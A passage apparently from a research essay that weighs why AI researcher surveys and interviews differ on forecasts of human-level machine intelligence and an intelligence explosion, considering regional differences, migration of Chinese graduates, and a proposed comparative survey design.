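The interviewees and the surveys could both be right. Someone could expect HLMI by 2045 and still reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. The comparison group also differs, because Silicon Valley includes the companies building the largest models, where people may be much more optimistic than the average North American graduate. Opinion may also have changed between the 2023 survey and the interviews two years later, perhaps most among North American researchers.

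Migration could also reconcile the two. If researchers in China are sceptical and most Asian graduates in the surveys worked elsewhere, the early forecasts could come mainly from people who left. The 2018 results by region of residence weakly suggested the same. Together, these two weak pieces of evidence make the explanation worth testing but do not establish it.

Surveys in China cannot settle the question on their own, because they have no foreign group for comparison. Yi Zeng and Kang Sun also asked about a different target from HLMI, namely whether humanity can and should develop strong AI. A direct test would put the same HLMI question, in the same framing and at the same time, to Chinese researchers in China, Chinese researchers abroad and American researchers. The AI Impacts questionnaires also included a question on how likely an intelligence explosion is, and the median answer in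 2023 was "about even chance". Splitting those answers by region and by country of first degree would show whether graduates of Chinese universities share the scepticism that the interviewees described.
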